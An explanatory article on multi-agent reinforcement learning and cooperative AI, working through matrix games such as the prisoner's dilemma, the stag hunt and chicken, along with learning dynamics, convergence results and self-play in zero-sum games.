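# Multi-agent reinforcement learning and cooperative AI: how learning agents interact, generalise to new partners and affect safety

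## What are multi-agent reinforcement learning and cooperative AI?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents learning by trial and error in an environment where other agents are also learning. An agent here is any program that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a player in a video game, a warehouse robot or a trading program. Cooperative AI, a younger field that has had that name since 2020, studies how machines and people can find and keep arrangements that leave all of them better off. The two fields overlap most where agents could gain by working together but each has some reason not to cooperate.

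Both fields take their basic concepts from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) compares the vocabularies of game theory and reinforcement learning and shows that many pairs of terms mean the same thing. For example, "best response" in game theory is the same operation as "greedy policy improvement" in reinforcement learning.

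### One agent learning alone

A warehouse robot stands in a corridor, three squares from the chute where it must drop a parcel. The *state* of the environment is the robot's square. At each time step the robot picks an *action*, left or right, and the environment returns a new state and a *reward*, a number the designer chooses. Here the reward is minus 1 for a move that does not reach the chute and plus 10 for the move that does, which ends the episode. The robot's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action from what it has observed. For a short corridor, the policy can be a list with one action for each square. In harder problems it is usually a neural network, and it often assigns a probability to each action.

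The robot aims to maximise its *return*, the total reward over the episode, with later rewards possibly discounted. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, a reward that arrives t steps later is multiplied by 0.9ᵗ. Going straight to the chute gives a return of −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2. A robot that first steps the wrong way gets −1 for each of four moves before it collects its 10, so its return is about 3.1.

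Nobody gives the robot these sums. One standard way to learn them is Q-learning, which Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*, describe along with its alternatives. The robot keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it can get after taking action a in state s. After each move it shifts that estimate part of the way, by a step size α, towards the reward r it has just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′:

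Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

If α is one half, all estimates start at zero and the robot walks straight to the chute twice, the first trip raises the estimate for "right" on the last square from 0 to 5. On the second trip, the estimate for "right" one square earlier rises from −0.5 to 1.5, because the estimate for the last square is now positive. Value spreads backwards from the chute with repeated trips. With finitely many states and actions, and suitable step sizes, the estimates provably converge to the correct ones. The proof assumes that the corridor always responds to the robot's moves in the same way. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly, without a table of estimates, to favour actions that were followed by high returns.

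### Several agents: the Markov game

A second robot in the corridor breaks that assumption as soon as it starts to learn. It also changes how the problem is described, because where each robot ends up now depends on what both do. The standard model is the Markov game, an environment with several agents in which the next state and each agent's reward depend on every agent's actions. In the *partially observable* version, each agent sees only part of the state.

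| Symbol | Meaning | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| N = {1, …, n} | The agents | Two robots |
| S | The possible states s | The squares of both robots |
| Aᵢ | The actions open to agent i | Left, right, wait |
| **a** = (a₁, …, aₙ) | The joint action: one action from each agent, all at once | (right, wait) |
| P(s′ ∣ s, **a**) | The probability that state s′ follows joint action **a** in state s | Two robots that enter one square both bounce back |
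| Rᵢ(s, **a**) | The reward of agent i | 10 to the robot that delivers, −1 for any other step |
| Ωᵢ | The observations that agent i can receive | What lies within range of its camera |
| Oᵢ(o ∣ s) | The probability that agent i observes o in state s | The camera sometimes misses the other robot |
| γ | The discount factor, between 0 and 1 | 0.9 |

Agent i's policy πᵢ gives the probability of each action after a given history of observations and actions. The agent's objective is to maximise the expected value of its return, Σₜ γᵗ Rᵢ(sₜ, **a**ₜ). Because **a**ₜ contains every agent's action, each agent's expected return depends on the other agents' policies as well as its own.

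Papers differ in how they define observations and policies. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) draws each player's observation at random, independently of the others', whereas in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) the state determines what each player sees. Whether policies use memory matters more for cooperation. Policies in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* depend on the agent's whole history, while *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) defines a policy as a function of the current observation. An agent without memory cannot reward or punish a co-player for earlier actions unless its current observation still contains some trace of them.

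With one agent, the model reduces to the ordinary single-agent problem. With one state and one time step, it reduces to a table of payoffs, which game theorists call a matrix game.

### Common interest, conflict and mixed motives

The reward functions Rᵢ determine what kind of game the agents are in. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which set out the field under that name, places situations on a line from pure common interest to pure conflict. Under pure common interest, anything that raises one agent's payoff raises the others' too. The warehouse is such a case if its owner credits both robots with every parcel that either delivers. Under pure conflict, one agent's gain is always another's loss, as in chess. The broad class of mixed-motive settings lies between these ends, with interests that partly agree and partly conflict. Two robots that earn rewards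 only for their own parcels but must share a corridor are in a mixed-motive setting, because each would like the right of way and neither gains from a collision.

Pure conflict is rare among possible games. When two players each have two options and rank the four outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Pure conflict is rarer still with a third player, since two of the three can usually gain by combining against the other. The situations that people and machines meet may have a different mix, and Dafoe and colleagues present the rarity of pure conflict in real life only as their belief.

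By 2020, machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers directed around 10 to 15 per cent of their citations of multi-agent work to situations of pure conflict, according to an estimate that used keywords as a rough guide to each paper's subject. The share was 2 per cent in economics and 4 per cent in other multi-agent research. Many of the field's celebrated results had come from chess, go, poker and StarCraft, and an agent can learn nothing about cooperation from two-player versions of such games.

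### Three games in miniature

Three matrix games show most of what can go wrong between agents with mixed motives. Each cell below gives the row player's payoff first and the column player's second. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

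A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each agent, such that no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. We can find one in a table by checking each cell to see whether either player would do better by switching. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player who switches to defection gets 5 instead of 3. When only one player defects, the cooperator can switch and get 1 instead of 0. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium. Moving from there to mutual cooperation would be a *Pareto improvement*, a change that leaves at least one agent better off and none worse off, but neither player can bring it about alone.

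In the stag hunt, two hunters separately choose whether to hunt a stag or a hare. They can catch a stag only if they both hunt it, but either is sure to catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Row hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Row hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The stag hunt has two equilibria, one where both hunters go for stag and one where both go for hare. A hunter who switches alone from stag to hare drops from 4 to 3, and one who switches alone from hare to stag drops from 3 to 0. The stag equilibrium is a Pareto improvement on the hare equilibrium, but reaching it takes trust. If p is the probability that the other hunter goes for stag, hunting stag yields 4p on average, which beats the certain 3 from hunting hare only when p exceeds three quarters. Two hunters who would both prefer the stag may therefore keep hunting hare indefinitely.

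Chicken is a game between two drivers heading straight for each other. Doubling the payoffs that Dafoe and colleagues use gives this table:

| Chicken | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Row goes straight** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

This game has two equilibria in which each driver makes a definite choice. In both, one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and each driver prefers the one where the other swerves. The three outcomes without a crash are all Pareto improvements on the crash, but none is a Pareto improvement on another. The game also has an equilibrium in which the drivers choose at random, each going straight with probability one half. Neither can then gain by changing their own odds, each averages a payoff of 1.5, and they crash one time in four.

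All three games are social dilemmas, because temptation or fear can lead each player to act in a way that leaves everyone worse off if everyone does it. In the stag hunt, the only pressure is fear, since a player has no temptation to desert a willing partner but may worry about being left to hunt alone. In chicken, the pressure is temptation, because a driver who expects the other to swerve does better by going straight, though one who expects the other to go straight does better by swerving. The prisoner's dilemma has both pressures, which is why defection is the better choice whatever the other player does.

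### What repetition changes

When agents interact repeatedly, each can base its actions on how the other behaved before. The best-known policy that does this in the prisoner's dilemma is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the co-player's previous move. Dafoe and colleagues, following the political scientist Robert Axelrod, say it succeeds because it is nice (it never defects first), provocable, forgiving and clear enough for others to understand.

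Suppose the game goes on indefinitely with discount factor γ, and one player is committed to tit-for-tat. The other player's future rewards then depend on the past only through their own last move, so they face a single-agent problem with two states, and one of three replies must be best.

| Reply to tit-for-tat | Payoffs by round | Return | γ = 0.6 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3, 3, 3, 3, … | 3 / (1 − γ) | 7.5 | 30 |
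| Always defect | 5, 1, 1, 1, … | 5 + γ / (1 − γ) | 6.5 | 14 |
| Defect and cooperate by turns | 5, 0, 5, 0, … | 5 / (1 − γ²) | 7.8 | 26.3 |

Steady cooperation is at least as good as steady defection once γ reaches one half, and at least as good as alternating between the two once γ reaches two thirds. Two tit-for-tat players are therefore in Nash equilibrium when γ is at least two thirds, and they cooperate in every round. The payoffs in each round haven't changed, but future rounds now carry enough weight that a player gains nothing overall by defecting.

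This arrangement is fragile. After one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players retaliate against each other endlessly, each alternating between 5 and 0 and averaging 2.5 instead of 3. A patient player would do better to forgive the defection. A stricter test, *subgame perfection*, requires that the policies remain an equilibrium after every possible history, including those that contain mistakes. Dafoe and colleagues give tit-for-tat as an example of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, but with their payoffs this is true only when γ = 1/3, and with the payoffs used here it is never true. Here, answering a lone defection in kind is worthwhile only if γ is at most two thirds, and continuing to defect after both have defected is worthwhile only if γ is at most one quarter. No discount factor meets both conditions and also makes cooperation worth starting. A harsher policy, which cooperates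 until anyone defects and then defects for ever, is subgame-perfect whenever γ is at least one half, but it never recovers from an error.

Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Two players who always defect are in equilibrium at every discount factor, since neither gains by cooperating alone. Unequal arrangements can also be equilibria. Suppose Row defects in every third round while Column always cooperates, and both know that any departure from this pattern will bring permanent defection. Row then averages about 3.7 a round and Column 2. A patient Column complies because permanent defection would yield only 1 a round. This is an instance of a general result called the folk theorem. In this game, if the players are patient enough, some equilibrium supports any pair of average payoffs that the table can produce and that gives each player more than 1.

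Du and colleagues attribute social dilemmas in general to this abundance of poor equilibria in mixed-motive games. As a result, maximising return does not by itself determine the outcome that learning agents reach, which also depends on where they start, how they explore and who their co-players are.

Repetition no longer supports cooperation if the players know which round is last. Nobody can punish a defection in the final round, so both players defect there. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. Dafoe and colleagues point out that this requires each player to know that the other knows the length of the game, and so on through many levels. Players who reason less deeply can go on cooperating, so better mutual understanding sometimes leaves both worse off.

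### Cooperative AI as a field

In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues defined cooperative AI as work on the problem of helping "individuals, humans and machines, to find ways to improve their joint welfare". They kept the definition narrow because they feared the term would otherwise expand to cover related goals such as trustworthy AI and beneficial AI. Sarit Kraus had already argued in 1997 for studying cooperation under mixed motives, and biologists, economists and political scientists had worked on cooperation for much longer. Dafoe and colleagues suggested that these groups would learn more by talking to one another about a common problem.

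It groups the abilities that cooperation requires under four heads, and small games show what each contributes.

*Understanding* means taking into account the consequences of actions and the behaviour, beliefs and preferences of others. For example, two researchers, Row and Column, are each choosing whether to work on problem C or problem D. Column prefers C whatever Row does, while Row is happy with either as long as they work together. If Row knows this, both choose C and each get a payoff of 1. If Row wrongly expects Column to choose D and so chooses D, Row gets 0 and Column gets 0.5, even though neither wanted to defect.

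*Communication* helps when players know the payoffs but cannot tell which equilibrium to expect. A stag hunter who announces "stag" can be believed, since a player who intends to hunt hare gets 3 whatever the other player does and so gains nothing by lying. In chicken, communication helps less, because each driver wants the other to believe "I am going straight", which gives the other a reason to ignore the claim.

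*Commitment* is the ability to make threats and promises that others can rely on. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the players already know everything relevant, and talking does not change the payoffs. But if Row can bind itself to cooperate if and only if Column does, Column gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. If Row promised to cooperate unconditionally, Column would do better to defect and get 5. Commitment can also give one player an advantage over another. In chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel gets 3 and leaves the other with 1.

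*Institutions* are the rules, norms and organisations that shape the game. A rule that fines every defector 3 lowers the payoffs for defection from 5 and 1 to 2 and −2, which makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. Reputation systems work less directly, by linking encounters so that strangers face something like a repeated game. Work on institutions usually takes the viewpoint of a planner who cares about a whole population, whereas the other three abilities mostly belong to individual agents.

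Cooperative AI differs from AI alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue what the person it serves intends. Dafoe and colleagues call alignment a "vertical" problem, between a principal and the machine acting for it, and cooperation a "horizontal" one, among several principals whose preferences all count. Cooperative AI takes those preferences as given. If two owners each have a perfectly faithful agent and the agents play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each agent will serve its owner by defecting. Both owners then get 1 instead of the 3 they would have got if both agents had cooperated, and making either agent more loyal would not change that.

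Joint welfare is not always a definite aim. Dafoe and colleagues consider it "relatively well defined" once the situation and the set of agents are given. This holds in the prisoner's dilemma, where both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but in the game of chicken the aim leaves open which driver should give way. Somebody must also decide which agents to include. Two sellers who agree to keep prices high improve their joint welfare at their customers' expense. Dafoe and colleagues list such collusion among the possible harms of their own programme, along with the exclusion of outsiders and better means of coercion.

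In May 2021, Dafoe and five colleagues announced the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in the field, in a commentary in *Nature*. The University of Waterloo's summary of the commentary stresses the need for more work on cooperative games, norms and tools that help people cooperate. The Center for Emerging Risk Research, since renamed Macroscopic Ventures according to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* entry, provided $15 million. The ability to understand others also helps a deceiver, and the ability to keep promises also makes threats credible. The foundation therefore favours work on skills that raise welfare across many environments over work on skills that are equally useful for causing harm.

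The field now includes deployed language-model agents, which are large language models run in a loop with memory and tools so that they can act. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a team of one lead and 999 helpers that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Early attempts at the original version had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. Most such teams still work for a single principal, but agents with different owners are beginning to meet on shared infrastructure, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's call for proposals, *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that current agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, but struggle with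 lasting peers that have their own goals.

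## Why is learning harder when the other agents are learning too?

The convergence proof for Q-learning assumes that the environment's responses are fixed. It still holds if a second robot with a fixed policy enters the corridor, because the first robot can treat it as part of the environment. The proof no longer applies if the second robot learns. Each time that robot changes its policy, the same move by the first robot from the same square starts to have different results. From any one agent's point of view, the environment changes as its co-players learn, which is called *non-stationarity*.

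In the stag hunt, a learner's value estimate can lag behind changes in its partner's behaviour. A hunter whose partner goes for stag nine times in ten earns 3.6 on average from stag and 3 from hare. If the partner drifts to three times in ten, the average for stag falls to 1.2, but the hunter's estimate starts at 3.6 and falls at a rate set by the step size α. On average, it drops below 3 after three more stag hunts if α is 0.1, and after 29 if α is 0.01. The convergence proof requires step sizes that shrink towards zero, so a learner that meets the proof's conditions reacts more and more slowly to a partner that may still be changing.

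One way to avoid this is to train one learner to control every agent, but ten agents with five actions each have nearly ten million joint actions. The simplest alternative is *independent learning*, in which each agent optimises its own return and treats the others as part of the environment. Du and colleagues note that this hurts performance because it ignores non-stationarity. They also cite Leibo and colleagues, who argue that, on the contrary, a changing population can push learners out of poor habits they would otherwise never leave.

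### Three games worked by hand

With two players and two actions each, we can calculate exactly how independent learning proceeds. Let p be the probability that Row picks the first action and q the probability that Column does. Each player repeatedly shifts its probability in the direction that raises its own expected payoff, treating the other player's probability as fixed. If Row's payoffs are a and b in the top row of the payoff table and c and d in the bottom row, the gradient of Row's expected payoff in p is uq − (d − b), where u = a + d − b − c. Column's gradient has the same form, with its own constant u′.

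In the third game below, matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. Row wins 1 from Column if the coins match and loses 1 to Column if they differ.

| Game | First action | Row's gradient in p | Column's gradient in q | u × u′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | −(1 + q) | −(1 + p) | 1 |
| Stag hunt | Hunt stag | 4q − 3 | 4p − 3 | 16 |
| Matching pennies | Show heads | 4q − 2 | 2 − 4p | −16 |

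Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, proved that the last column largely determines what happens when the steps are infinitely small. The policies converge to a Nash equilibrium if the product is positive, but may circle forever if it is negative.

In the prisoner's dilemma, if Row cooperates with probability p and Column with probability q, Row's expected payoff is 1 − p + 4q − pq. Its gradient in p is negative whatever q is, so Row always learns to cooperate less. Suppose both players start at 0.9 and move by 0.1 times their gradient. Row's first step lowers p to 0.71, which would raise Row's payoff from 2.89 to 3.25 if Column stayed put. But Column makes the same move at the same time, and Row gets 2.63. After seven steps both players always defect and get 1 each. If they could move together, with p = q, each would get 1 + 3p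 − p². The slope of this payoff, 3 − 2p, is always positive, so they would learn to cooperate fully. When they learn separately, they converge quickly and reliably to a bad outcome, and non-stationarity is not the cause, because defection is the best reply to any co-player, changing or not.

In the stag hunt, the outcome depends on where the hunters start. Row's gradient is positive only when q is above three quarters, and Column's only when p is. Two hunters who both start above that level end up hunting stag, and two who both start below it end up hunting hare. If they start on opposite sides, the one more likely to hunt stag becomes less likely to do so while the other becomes more likely, and the outcome depends on whether p + q began above or below 1.5. Only one eighth of the possible starting pairs lead to stag, so two hunters who start at random will usually end up hunting hare, though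 both prefer stag. If the hare were worth 2 instead of 3, that share would rise to one half.

In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to show heads half the time. If Row shows heads more often than that, Column shifts towards tails, then Row follows, then Column moves back towards heads. With infinitely small steps, the players' probabilities of showing heads, (p, q), travel in a circle around the equilibrium. A real algorithm takes steps of finite size η along the tangent, so each step ends slightly outside the circle it started on. The squared distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of 1 + 16η² with each step. With η = 0.05, players who start 0.1 away spiral out to the edge of the square of possible strategies in 80 to 90 steps.

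Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, showed that the spiral disappears if the players take turns updating, each responding to the other's latest policy. In matching pennies, if x and y are the distances of p and q from one half, taking turns keeps x² + y² + 4ηxy constant, so the players cycle without drifting outwards. The proof assumes strategies have no upper or lower limits, so it applies to probabilities only while they stay clear of 0 and 1. Other methods, such as the extragradient method, bend each step inwards and do reach the equilibrium.

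Singh and colleagues proved that when the policies circle, each player's average payoff still approaches its payoff at a Nash equilibrium, which is zero in matching pennies. Finite steps give the same result if they shrink fast enough, because the total outward drift is then limited. But an agent deployed with the policy from a single point on the circle can do badly. A Row player that shows heads 80 per cent of the time loses an average of 0.6 a round to an opponent who always shows tails. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives a general method for turning a learning rule whose average policies converge into one whose current policies converge. It works for two-player matrix games and some networks of such games.

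### Does it help to watch the other agent?

An agent that can see its co-player's actions has more information to learn from than one that sees only its own rewards. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, tested how much this helps in repeated matrix games where both agents always receive the same reward. Because the agents had no conflict of interest, any failure had to come from how they learned.

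The *independent learners* kept one Q-value for each of their own actions. The *joint-action learners* kept one for each combination of both players' actions, and weighted these by how often the co-player had chosen each action. Both explored at random at first and gradually favoured the actions with the highest estimated values.

In the easiest game, the agents earned 10 if their actions matched and nothing if they did not. Both kinds of agent learned to match, settling on each of the two solutions in about half of the trials. The joint-action learners did only slightly better, because when such an agent averages its joint estimates over what it expects the co-player to do, it gets roughly the value that an independent learner learns directly.

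Two harder games showed how agents with identical interests can still end up with a poor result. In the *penalty game*, k is zero or negative:

| Penalty game | A plays 1 | A plays 2 | A plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B plays 1** | 10 | 0 | k |
| **B plays 2** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **B plays 3** | k | 0 | 10 |

While both agents explore at random, actions 1 and 3 each earn (10 + k)/3 on average and action 2 earns 2/3. If the penalty k is worse than −8, action 2, the safe action, looks best to both agents, and each agent that adopts it gives the other more reason to do the same. Claus and Boutilier found that the agents became less likely to reach one of the outcomes worth 10 as the penalty grew, and at −100 they were almost certain to settle for the outcome worth 2.

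| Climbing game | A plays 1 | A plays 2 | A plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B plays 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **B plays 2** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **B plays 3** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

In the *climbing game*, early exploration makes action 3 look best to both agents, so they start by choosing it and earning 5. B then finds that action 2 gives 6 as long as A sticks to action 3. After B switches, A finds that action 2 gives 7. They stay there because the reward drops to −30 if either agent tries action 1 alone, and they would get 11 only if both switched to it at the same time.

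Claus and Boutilier argued that both kinds of learner reach some equilibrium of these games with probability approaching one, provided that every agent keeps trying all its actions but explores less and less. The equilibrium may not be the best one. Convergence can also be very slow, because the decline in exploration that makes agents settle also delays each step of a climb like the one from 5 to 7.

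Joint-action learners could do better once they used their extra information to explore. In one variant, agents rated each action by the best reward it could bring, weighted by how likely the co-player was to choose the matching action. In the penalty game, these agents reached an outcome worth 10 every time. Agents that left out this weighting did badly, because the game has two best outcomes and they had no way to agree on one. An independent learner cannot use this method, because it has no estimates for joint actions. Larger teams also face the problem of credit assignment, working out whose action earned a shared reward.

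### Which equilibrium do learners reach?

Both the stag hunt and the penalty game have several stable outcomes, some of which are worse for everybody. This creates a problem of *equilibrium selection*. Local convergence proofs do not help with this, because they guarantee that learners who get close enough to a stable equilibrium will reach it, but not which one they will get close to.

Safe equilibria have an advantage. If one hunter unexpectedly switches, a partner who was hunting stag loses 4, while a partner who was hunting hare loses nothing. Game theorists call the hare equilibrium *risk-dominant* and the stag equilibrium *payoff-dominant*. Some simple learners reinforce actions that earned high rewards and occasionally try others. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (2025) attributes their tendency to end up at the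 worse equilibrium to the greater loss that stag hunters risk.

Settling for hare gives an agent some protection against an unreliable partner. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents learned a stag hunt with many time steps by self-play, meaning that they trained alongside copies of themselves. The most risk-averse agents settled on hare, with team returns near 20, while the least risk-averse settled on stag, with team returns near 60. When the experimenters disturbed the partner's behaviour, the hare hunters kept most of their return, while the stag hunters lost much of theirs. The better choice in this game therefore depends on how far an agent can rely on its partner.

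Some learning rules favour better equilibria. In *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025), players explore more when their payoffs are low, so they soon abandon bad equilibria and rarely leave good ones. If all players set their exploration in the same way, the process favours the equilibrium that gives most to the worst-off player, so in the stag hunt they hunt stag most of the time. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026), Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues had each agent account for how its actions affect what its co-player learns, which is the idea behind opponent shaping. This made learners more likely to enter the region around a cooperative equilibrium in both the stag hunt and the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

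### When does independent learning converge?

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that, for some families of games, no *uncoupled* learning rule always converges to the Nash equilibrium. A rule is uncoupled if a player's updates may depend on everyone's behaviour and on that player's own payoffs, but not on the payoffs of others. The gradient learners and Q-learners above are all uncoupled.

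Matching pennies shows the underlying problem. Row's gradient, 4q − 2, does not depend on Row's own strategy, p. At an equilibrium where players randomise, each is indifferent between its actions, so a player who drifts away has no incentive to return. The general proof, as *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026) presents it, uses three-player games with one payoff parameter that a player cannot observe. Changing this parameter changes that player's equilibrium strategy. Since the player cannot tell these games apart, it must be willing to stay at any of those strategies, so it does not correct its own drift. When this is true of every player, the system cannot be stable.

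So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, asked which equilibria uncoupled learners can still find. The standard kinds of learner reliably converge to an equilibrium only if it is *strict*, meaning that each player has a single best response to the others' actions. Mutual defection is strict, so a very stable outcome can be bad for everyone. So and Ma proved that if learners that start near a randomised equilibrium stay near it under a broad class of learning rules, then no joint change of policy would make all the players better off, setting aside any part of a player's payoff that its own choices cannot affect. In matching pennies, for example, slow learners orbit the equilibrium, and no change could benefit both players. The stag hunt also has a randomised equilibrium, with p and q both at three quarters, but learners move away from it, and both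 players would be better off hunting stag.

Memory loosens the restriction. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) shows that uncoupled learners with extra internal variables can reach some randomised equilibria that the standard rules cannot. The extra variables let the learners respond to trends as well as to the current situation.

In 2023, Milionis and colleagues published a stronger impossibility result that covers all rules, including those that use every player's payoffs. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that it depends on a game with unusual numerical coincidences and on a demanding definition of convergence. In games without such coincidences, some rules always converge. One is to choose an equilibrium and move straight towards it. But working out the first step is as hard as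 computing the equilibrium, and nobody knows an efficient method for that. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every rule that always converges has this problem, unless Nash equilibria turn out to be easy to compute.

Positive results therefore apply to games with special structure. According to *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026), researchers have proved that independent policy-gradient and Q-learning methods can converge in two-player zero-sum Markov games. The other main class is *potential games*, in which a single function tracks what each player gains by changing its own policy. When an independent learner improves its own return in such a game, it also increases this shared function.

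The outcome that maximises the potential function need not be good for the players. The prisoner's dilemma is a potential game with the function −p − q − pq, which is highest when both players defect. For the stag hunt, the function is 4pq − 3p − 3q, which has peaks at both equilibria, and the peak where both players hunt hare is higher.

*High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) extended the guarantees to Markov games that have only an approximate potential. Each player sees the state and its own costs, but not the other players' policies or payoffs. The guarantee bounds how much a player could still gain by switching policy, averaged over training. Part of this bound shrinks with more training. Halving that part takes about 16 times as much training if the players hold their policies fixed while they collect data, and about 180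 times as much if they update at every time step. The rest is a fixed error that depends partly on how far the game is from having an exact potential.

### Networks and information about co-players

Most of these results let every agent affect every other. In earlier simulations of that case, learning with little exploration could fail to converge with as few as five agents. In *Convergence and Connectivity*, Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025) studied Q-learners that each play a matrix game with their neighbours in a random network. They proved that learning converges if the exploration rate exceeds the product of two numbers. One measures how far the game between neighbours is from pure conflict. The other depends on the network, and in a large random network it is close to the average number of neighbours.

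Exploration helps because it pulls each agent's policy back towards an even mix of actions, a self-correction that matching pennies lacks. In games of pure conflict the first number is zero, so any amount of exploration is enough. But agents that keep exploring settle some distance from the Nash equilibrium.

In simulations of one such game, the number of neighbours each agent had affected convergence much more than the total number of agents. When each pair of agents had a 5 per cent chance of being linked, learning converged at moderate exploration rates with more than 150 agents. When the chance was 75 per cent, learning could fail to converge with only 25.

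Having fewer links between agents can also reduce mutual defection. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) trained 32 agents to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with randomly chosen neighbours. Each agent had its own neural network and saw only its opponent's previous action. In random graphs where each pair had more than a 20 per cent chance of a link, most runs ended in complete mutual defection. This was less common in sparser graphs and in graphs with longer paths between agents.

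Son and colleagues suggest that an agent with many neighbours seldom meets the same strategy twice in a row, which reduces the value of future cooperation, much as a lower discount factor would. The number of neighbours cannot be the only cause, because defection also spread when they rewired graphs to shorten the paths while keeping the average number of neighbours constant. They think short paths let defection spread through the population before cooperation can become established.

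In a second experiment the agents could choose their partners, and more information sometimes reduced cooperation. When agents saw only the opponent's last action, mutual cooperation became common. When they also saw who the opponent was, it fell below 30 per cent of interactions. With five or ten past actions visible as well, it recovered to above 50 per cent, no longer clearly different from the results without identities. Son and colleagues attribute the drop to cooperators having more to learn than defectors. A defector only needs to learn how to exploit the partner it has picked, while a cooperator is picked by many others and must learn to retaliate against each defector separately.

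## How are agents trained for pure competition and for teamwork?

Independent learners can fail even in games with two players and two actions. Researchers have had more success with games of pure conflict or pure common interest, where it is clear what a good result would be. In a two-player zero-sum game such as chess, the payoffs always add up to zero, and an agent can train against copies of itself. In a team game, all agents receive the same reward, and training can use information that the agents will lack when they act.

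### Why self-play suits two-player zero-sum games

When a zero-sum game has many equilibria, it does not matter which one a player learns. Suppose (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria, and u is Row's expected payoff. Row cannot gain by leaving x, so u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y). Column cannot gain by leaving y′, and Column's gain is Row's loss, so u(x′, y) ≥ u(x′, y′). Therefore u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y′), and the same argument with the pairs exchanged gives the reverse. All four combinations therefore give Row the same expected payoff v, called the *value* of the game, and (x, y′) is also an equilibrium.

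An equilibrium policy also guarantees a minimum payoff. At (x, y), Column already holds Row's payoff to v, the lowest possible against x, so x earns at least v against any opponent. In matching pennies, v is zero, and a player who shows heads at random half the time breaks even on average against anyone. That includes an opponent who always shows tails, whom a player exploiting the pattern would beat every time.

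In two-player zero-sum games, a copy of the agent is a good enough training partner. If no policy can beat the agent's own, two copies of it are in equilibrium, and the agent is also safe against opponents it has never met. This argument fails outside zero-sum games. In a game of chicken, two drivers will crash if each follows the "go straight" half of a different equilibrium. Team-mates who learned different conventions in separate training runs can fail in the same way. The guarantee also does not hold with a third player, because two opponents can combine against one.

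### Fictitious play and policy-space response oracles

The simplest form of self-play trains each new policy to beat the one before it. In rock-paper-scissors, the policies cycle endlessly through rock, paper and scissors. In *fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player instead works out how often the opponent has made each move in all previous rounds and picks the best reply to that mixture.

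The table follows two copies that both start with rock and repeat their last move when two replies are equally good. The last column shows how much an opponent could win per round by playing the best reply to the average of all moves so far.

| Rounds played | Rock, paper, scissors so far | Best reply | Gain from best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Paper | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1, 3, 0 | Scissors | 0.50 |
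| 10 | 1, 3, 6 | Rock | 0.30 |
| 19 | 10, 3, 6 | Paper | 0.21 |
| 31 | 10, 15, 6 | Scissors | 0.16 |

The players still cycle, in longer and longer runs, but their average play approaches the equilibrium of choosing each move one third of the time. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that average play approaches equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum matrix game. As in matching pennies, the average policy is safer to deploy than the latest one.

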